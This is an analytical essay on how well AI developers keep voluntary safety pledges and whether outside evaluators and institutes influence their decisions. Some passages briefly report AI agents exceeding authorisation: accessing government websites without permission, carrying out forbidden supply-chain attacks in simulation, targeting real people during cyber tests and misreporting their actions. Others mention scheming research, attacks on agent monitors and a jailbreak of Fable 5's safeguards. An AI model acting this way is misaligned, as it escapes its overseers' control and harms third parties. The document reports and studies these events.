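In 2023 the companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. Nobody can observe empowerment directly, so a checker has to decide what counts as evidence of it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed this pledge in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They gave a company the point if it publicly identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, and only Google and Inflection met both conditions.

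In this way, Wang and colleagues turned all eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, which made 480 scores across 16 companies. They used material the companies had published by the end of 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and policies, and ignored leaks and press reports. If a question concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. Two researchers scored every question separately, giving a source and a quotation for each decision, and the whole group settled any disagreements. A company got zero on a question if they found no adequate evidence.

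Ideally, checkers write their criteria before they see the answers, so that they can't adjust the criteria to suit a company. Wang and colleagues refined some of theirs later, when disagreements between the two scorers exposed unclear wording. The scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 per cent. They would have agreed on about half if each had awarded points at random, at the rate in the final results, so the result was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements largely to vague promises and uneven documentation.

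The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Each of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher than any of the other ten companies. The first seven signatories also scored higher on average than later signatories, but six of those seven are the Forum's members, so this is nearly the same finding. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 36.7 per cent. The results don't show whether the Forum improved its members' conduct or companies that publish a lot about safety were more likely to join.

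Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Wang and colleagues asked whether each company described its security practices for the weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and restricted access to the staff who needed it. Eleven companies scored zero and none got all three points.

Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. Companies averaged 92.2 per cent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either. The eight that did averaged 83.9 per cent. All 16 got a point for joining a forum where companies can share information, because they belonged to NIST's consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their agreements with the US centre.

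### What a company's silence means

Wang and colleagues' scores measure disclosure, and are only indirect evidence of conduct. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about how, because a description might help a thief, would get zero, while one that published an excellent security policy and then ignored it would get full marks. Apart from the commitment to report publicly on their models, the companies had never promised to publish any of this information.

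Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that each of the three questions on weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without becoming less secure. That is a good reason to ask for more openness, but a score of zero still isn't evidence that a company broke its promise.

A checker could avoid some of the confusion by counting the points a company doesn't address separately from those it fails. Suppose a company clearly meets 15 of the 30 points, clearly fails five and says nothing about the other ten. The method that Wang and colleagues used gives it 50 per cent, but its true score could be anywhere from 50 to 83 per cent. Publishing that range would show how much the score depends on the missing information.

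Checkers can also ask companies directly. The Future of Life Institute (2025) sent AI developers a questionnaire for its safety index, and OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its outside testers, along with the British and American institutes. A questionnaire lets a company fill gaps in its public record, but checkers still have to trust the answers or find other evidence. Anthropic received the highest overall grade in the July 2025 index, a C+.

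### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments were easier to check, at least at first, because companies had to produce a document by a deadline. On 8 February 2025, two days before the Paris summit, METR published a list of companies with frontier safety frameworks. The entry in METR's *Updates* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. All eight had signed in Seoul, so at least half of the original 16 signatories met the deadline. By March, Cohere, Magic, Naver and Nvidia had published frameworks too, for a total of at least twelve.

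A count like this shows only that the documents exist. As with the Forum's guidance, each company sets its own limits on risk and can change them later.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts precautions into numbered AI Safety Levels. In 2023 the company promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3, so that it would know in advance which signs of danger to look for next. It released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy by then had general thresholds for level 4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had originally promised. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy.

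### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more serious change in February 2026. It had promised to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe, and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that the revised policy dropped this promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

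Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Transformer that the original policy had been written "in terms of unilateral commitments". The argument is presumably that one company's pause does little good if its rivals carry on. That worry is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

This is fairly clear evidence that company pledges don't bind. Anthropic made the promise by publishing a policy and withdrew it by publishing another, and nobody had the power to object. The Seoul commitments still applied, including the one not to develop a model whose risks exceed the company's limits. But Anthropic sets those limits, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether a signatory has broken its commitments. Because the promise was in writing, the withdrawal was at least visible, and journalists reported it within the week.

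Anthropic now puts more weight on published risk reports, in which it argues that its models' risks are acceptable, and it lets outsiders review the argument. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to reveal much about the overall risk. It is a good sign that Anthropic let a critic publish an unfavourable verdict, but the verdict did not oblige the company to do anything.

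### Who pays the private evaluators

METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all tested models for leading developers, but their funding differs. METR relies mostly on donations. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its donors include the UK institute, and it earns a small amount from a contract with the EU AI Office. In the six months to August 2026, it secured funding commitments of about $71 million, roughly seven times the US centre's annual budget.

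The companies give METR no money, but they give it large numbers of free tokens, which it uses for testing, research and engineering. The tokens would be expensive to replace, so the companies have some leverage over METR.

Irregular, called Pattern Labs until 2025, has venture capital funding. Apollo offers a monitoring product called Watcher alongside its research. Unlike charities, businesses like these may want AI companies as customers, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

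All three also need a developer's permission to see anything that ordinary customers can't. OpenAI has given outside evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4. When METR reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI decided which kinds of recommendation were in scope. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, but a nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI's approval of METR's public account of the review. METR disclosed this at the top of the post.

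By early 2026 access had improved. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. METR said the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. In separate three-week exercises that year, METR staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents and found new weaknesses at both companies.

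Apollo specialises in research on *scheming*, in which a model secretly works against its developers. In July 2026 it found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. This doesn't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol is safe, because the other models could also be dangerous.

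### The promise to embed outsiders

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. By early December Anthropic had come close to keeping the promise with one organisation, METR, while OpenAI had let evaluators in under a considerably narrower arrangement.

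Six METR employees now have desks and company computers at Anthropic, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October. They can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, except for customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction covers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the team can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

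These terms are good as written, but there is little evidence yet to judge them by. As of 23 November, METR had published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, but nothing labelled as the embedded team's work.

SecureBio, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is a more surprising choice. Anthropic has said publicly that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. But it pays for Accenture's evaluation work, and the two firms have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with significant commercial ties to a developer should evaluate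 it.

OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The arrangements differ a good deal:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they are examining whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
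- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. METR had proposed a much broader survey.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** studies what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it look more like a contractor than an auditor.

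Apollo may publish two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information but can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The limits on conversations with staff are more worrying. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

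Employees may be reluctant to talk anyway. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

The assessors do not have the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It may do so, and the terms are already better than those for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, when the outside researchers had six days on site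 in total and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) gives those details and discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a gap that matters more for checking pledges. OpenAI says the work supports its promises under the Accord. Some of it does, since Apollo will study whether OpenAI could detect a model that was working against it, but an evaluator can learn a lot about a model without finding out whether the company kept its promises.

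### Where the law takes over

American states have begun to make some of these promises legal requirements. Illinois will require safety audits from 2028, so developers covered by its law won't be able to drop them by rewriting a policy. In October 2026, California adopted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. This should make it harder for a company to satisfy critics by hiring an unqualified auditor, though it won't by itself settle who pays the auditor. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act also provides for independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring.

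California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes ahead, a judge could order OpenAI to hand over internal messages that its embedded assessors have no right to read.

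## Judging whether any of this changes what developers do

A company can sign a pledge, let testers examine its model, receive their report and still release the model unchanged and on schedule. Judging whether the testers made a difference requires knowing what the company did with their findings and what it would have done without them.

### Four tests of influence

Suppose an institute finds a jailbreak in a model that is due out in two weeks. One can ask four things about the finding, each harder to show than the one before:

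- *Uptake*: did anyone act on it? The developer's engineers might block the jailbreak, for example.
- *Added value*: would they have acted anyway? If the company's own red team had found the same jailbreak a day earlier, the institute's report made no difference.
- *Costly change*: did the developer give up something valuable because of it, such as a launch date or a group of customers?
- *Less harm*: did fewer people get hurt or lose money? A delay achieves little if criminals simply use a competitor's model.

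Added value is easier to estimate if both teams keep lists. Suppose the developer's testers find 30 faults and the institute, working separately, finds 20, with 12 faults on both lists. The institute has added 8. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many faults the model has altogether, using a method that biologists use to count fish:

total ≈ (developer's faults × institute's faults) ÷ faults on both lists = 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50

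The two teams have found 38 different faults, so about 12 remain. The formula assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Developers don't normally publish such lists, so outsiders can't do this calculation for a real model.

### Why the evidence is thin

Much of the evidence is secret. The US centre stopped publishing most of its assessments in June 2026, and the UK institute shares a lot of its research only with certain agencies and companies, according to The Indian Express. A private finding may have delayed a launch without the public hearing about it, or a company may have ignored a serious warning. But an institute that had stopped a dangerous launch would have good reason to say so when it next asked for funding, and the company might want credit for its caution.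 So the lack of public examples is some evidence that institutes rarely stop launches.

Most of what the public learns about whether this work changes what developers do comes from developers, who want to look careful, and from institutes, which want to look useful. Press reports often repeat their claims in general terms. Eastern Eye, for instance, reported that the UK institute's findings were helping developers strengthen their safety measures, but didn't name a measure that had changed.

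There is also no comparison group. A company releases each model once, with or without outside testing. Comparing tested models with untested ones doesn't solve the problem, because careful developers are probably more willing to invite testers. The UK institute missed the pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, which created something like a natural experiment, but one model is too few to learn much from, and Anthropic had other outside testers.

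### The withdrawal of Fable 5

There appears to be no public case of a developer delaying, restricting or withdrawing a model because of an institute's finding. The closest case is the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, but the finding came from another company.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

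Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards. They made it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?* cites unnamed reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was involved in taking the matter to senior officials. The government reportedly issued the order after Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement covers jailbreaks, but Anthropic's account doesn't mention the Forum.

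The Amazon finding clearly led to a major change, since Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. It is much less clear that the change reduced harm. Anthropic says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its older Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, criminals lost very little when Fable 5 went offline. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the claim is specific enough for anyone with the Amazon report to check.

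Anthropic then trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The US centre tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The centre's known involvement therefore came after the decision to restrict the model. Its verdict may have helped get Fable 5 back on sale, which would also be a kind of influence.

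The dispute was partly about what counts as a serious jailbreak, which nobody had agreed on in advance. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. An agreed threshold would make it easier for an institute's finding to change a decision, because a developer couldn't wait for an unfavorable finding before arguing about what counts as serious.

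When OpenAI confirmed that it had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, it didn't cite a finding by the US centre or any other institute.

### What developers decided on their own evidence

Developers made several other costly decisions in 2026, which public accounts attribute to the companies' own tests or to incidents. The table lists them with the two government restrictions.

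| Decision | Who first found the problem | Known role of an institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits the release of Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | The UK institute tested the model and published its results six days after the announcement |
| Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a government order, June | Amazon researchers | The US centre tested the safeguards, according to Anthropic |
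| OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, June | No specific fault made public | None cited as a reason |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, August | Hugging Face found the break-in, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents | None known |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models, September | OpenAI, by its own account | None known |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI's researchers | The UK institute had measured a similar fault in GPT-6 Astra |

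Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because it was too good at finding dormant software bugs, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*. Anthropic announced that decision before the UK institute published its evaluation, so the published evaluation can't have caused it. Private results might have contributed, but there is no public evidence that they did.

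The August pause, which Axios reported, covered part of OpenAI's reinforcement learning and followed the attack on Hugging Face. The September pause came after OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. Some of these incidents involved Australian government systems and happened in June, about three months before the public learned of them.

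OpenAI announced on 28 September that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press report, says the company's researchers had raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users what it had done.

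This is close to the fault the UK institute had been measuring. On the same day, the institute reported that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, sometimes carried out forbidden supply-chain attacks in a simulation. OpenAI had known about earlier results since at least the start of September. The institute's test may have led OpenAI to look harder for the same fault in the next model, but OpenAI hasn't said so, and it might well have looked anyway after the summer's incidents.

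Safety may not have been OpenAI's only reason. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its authority, and the announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it had less to lose by waiting. Even so, holding back a finished model is a much bigger step than blocking a jailbreak. Gina Neff, of the University of Cambridge, told the BBC that independent tests by bodies such as the UK institute were "critical" because companies can't be relied on alone. Her point supports letting institutes influence launches, but it doesn't show that they already do.

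The UK institute did find one serious problem first, when agents in its own July tests targeted real people. Anthropic thanked the institute and later did its own analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour, alongside the institute's analysis in AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). OpenAI called for better standards for testing environments. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reported that OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited a real website during a test by the security company Irregular. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. OpenAI says its model mistook the website for part of the simulation.

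The institute's finding therefore had some uptake. Anthropic also paused outside cyber tests that August, but it already had a reason to, having disclosed three break-ins from its own tests a few days before the institute's announcement. The institute itself made the clearest sacrifice when it paused its most dangerous cyber tests and, according to Eastern Eye, suspended further testing of Mythos.

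### How governments used the Mythos evaluation

The institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview had a quicker effect on the British government. On 15 April 2026, two ministers cited it in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They asked boards to discuss cyber risk, obtain a government-backed security certificate called Cyber Essentials, and sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre.

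Six days later, Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services. In the letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black (2026) also cited the evaluation, told the operators to assess the risk from frontier models and said that Ofcom would contact them to check their progress. Recipients had more reason to act on this letter because they have legal security duties. By May, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority were assessing the risk and planning to brief leading banks, insurers and exchanges, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

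These letters are good evidence that ministers used the institute's work, but weaker evidence of how much that work added. Anthropic had already announced that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, so ministers would probably have said something even without the institute. The institute gave them an independent check and an updated estimate of how fast AI capabilities were growing, but the ministers acknowledged that the recommended precautions were the same as those for ordinary cyber threats.

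The two letters also described the same evaluation differently, which could reasonably leave a company that received both unsure how worried to be. Kendall and Jarvis called Mythos "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model the institute had assessed before, while Black called it "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities.

A rise in Cyber Essentials certificates or sign-ups to the warning service after the letters, compared with the usual trend, would be better evidence of influence. But it would show a change among the companies that might be attacked, not at Anthropic or OpenAI.

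### Rules, new institutes and money

In May 2026 a New York Times article, which The Indian Express republished, called the UK institute's work a "blueprint" for other governments and said the Trump administration was considering rules with some similarities to the British approach. The executive order that followed in June asked developers for early access to their models. This similarity is weak evidence that the US copied Britain, because the administration had an example at home in the US centre, which had been testing unreleased models since 2024. The order also gave the NSA the central role and made the benchmarks secret, which is quite different from the British arrangement.

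The case for Australia is stronger. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, met Australian government leaders in 2025, and the government announced its own institute that November. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney, who helped organise the visit, called the British institute a template. Australia already belonged to the international network and might have founded an institute anyway, but the visit could have affected its timing or design.

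Governments' spending is a mixed sign of how much they value the tests. Britain promised its institute more money after a summer of incidents, including the institute's own, while the American centre's budget stayed flat even though it had done dozens of evaluations. A bigger budget shows that ministers want more testing, but it doesn't show that developers respond to it.

### The charge of dependence

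Critics argue that an institute which needs a developer's permission can't be a tough examiner. Adan and colleagues draw on work by Meredith Whittaker, who argued that researchers who rely on industry resources feel pressure to avoid findings that could cost them future access. Nobody has to censor them for this to happen. Adan and colleagues ask four things about an evaluator's independence, and the UK institute's record on them is mixed:

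| Can the evaluator... | The UK institute's record |
|---|---|
| choose its targets without the provider's approval? | Yes for models that anyone can download, but not for closed models before release |
| publish without restriction? | It has published embarrassing results about OpenAI and Anthropic, but keeps much of its research private |
| continue through new releases? | Not reliably, since it missed Mythos 5.1 |
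| attack a model without risking its access? | So far, mostly yes: it had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested by May 2026 and continued to receive new ones |

Staff who move between the companies and the institute can create a subtler dependence. There is no public evidence that anyone has softened a finding to protect a past or future employer, but this would be hard to detect because a tester could do it by choosing a question less likely to embarrass the company.

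Developers can also gain credibility from being tested. Anthropic's claim that Mythos was dangerously good at hacking was a warning, but it also made the product sound impressive. The law firm Stephenson Harwood thought the UK evaluation partly confirmed the claim. Using a published test this way is legitimate because readers can check how the institute reached its conclusion. The US centre's praise for Fable 5's safeguards is more troubling because the public knows of it only through the company that benefits.

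In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six ways of governing AI, including the UK institute, against six requirements from political theory. He rated the institute "failing" on *corrigibility*, meaning whether outside bodies have enough authority to correct or stop an AI system. He rated the American medical regulator "strong" on this requirement because it can recall a device. The UK institute was "adequate" on accountability and on whether authority is held at the right level. It was "strained" on its public justification, its resilience and people's ability to contest decisions that affect them.

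The "failing" grade describes the institute's powers, so it would stay the same even if every developer followed its advice. Rost rated voluntary company commitments "strained" on corrigibility, a better mark than the institute's, because companies can correct their own models. This is odd, since adding an outside tester doesn't take that ability away. Rost accepts that another analyst might have marked the companies lower. He made all the ratings himself and offers the patterns as hypotheses for others to test.

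One of his practical points is easier to act on. When a developer refuses the institute access before a release, no one is required to tell Parliament or the public. A short public notice of the refusal would reveal no secrets and would give developers some reason not to refuse.

### What trust can obtain

Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that a trusted technical body gets information that a regulator wouldn't. The UK institute had already tested Mythos when the European Commission was still asking for access, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce its rules, so this case isn't a fair test of whether trust gets more access than legal power.

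The Fable 5 affair suggests that governments can also gain access through pressure. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity in exchange for having the controls lifted. On the same day, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work with its evaluators, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. Anthropic had already cooperated on testing for nearly two years, so pressure can't be the only reason it cooperates. It also offered computing power for government tests, which would help the testers but make them more dependent on the company.

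Dependence doesn't seem to have made the UK institute timid, since it hasn't protected OpenAI or Anthropic, which are among the companies whose cooperation it needs most. The reported White House request is a better explanation than retaliation for the institute's exclusion from the Mythos 5.1 tests, which came four weeks after it reported Mythos 5's behaviour.

The record therefore supports the defenders on whether a friendly institute can obtain and publish unwelcome information, but it supports the critics on what happens afterwards, because the developer decides whether to act and the institute can lose access without having a say. Good relations have helped get safeguards repaired, though there is still no public example of them changing a launch.

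The ratings below use the public evidence available in early December 2026. The last row is there for comparison, since it concerns a government order.

| Activity | Hardest test passed | Quality of evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking safeguards before release | Uptake, probably added value | Moderate | OpenAI says it blocked the attacks that the UK institute reported, but outsiders can't see what its own team had already found |
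| Measuring dangerous capabilities | Uptake, by governments | Good | Ministers and Ofcom cited the Mythos evaluation in public letters |
| Testing unprompted behaviour | Uptake | Moderate | Anthropic analysed Mythos 5's behaviour after the July incident, but no developer has credited an institute's test for a release decision |
| Sharing test software | Added value | Moderate | Apollo Research switched to Inspect although it had a working framework of its own |
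| Writing guidance for developers | None shown | Poor | Developers don't have to report whether they follow it |
| Funding research | None shown | Too early | Many of the projects are less than a year old |
| Testing jointly across borders | Uptake, by other institutes | Weak | The network's later guidance deals with problems that the exercises exposed |
| Warning rival companies | Uptake | Weak | The Frontier Model Forum says warnings made models safer, but gives no example |
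| Grading models publicly | None shown | Poor | Buyers can compare the grades, but it is unclear whether developers change models to improve them |
| Signing company pledges | Uptake, perhaps added value | Moderate | At least half of the original Seoul signatories published a framework by the deadline, but Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause |
| Embedding private evaluators | None shown | Too early | The arrangements began in autumn 2026 |
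| Ordering restrictions on Fable 5 | Costly change | Good | The model was offline for 19 days, though any reduction in harm is disputed |
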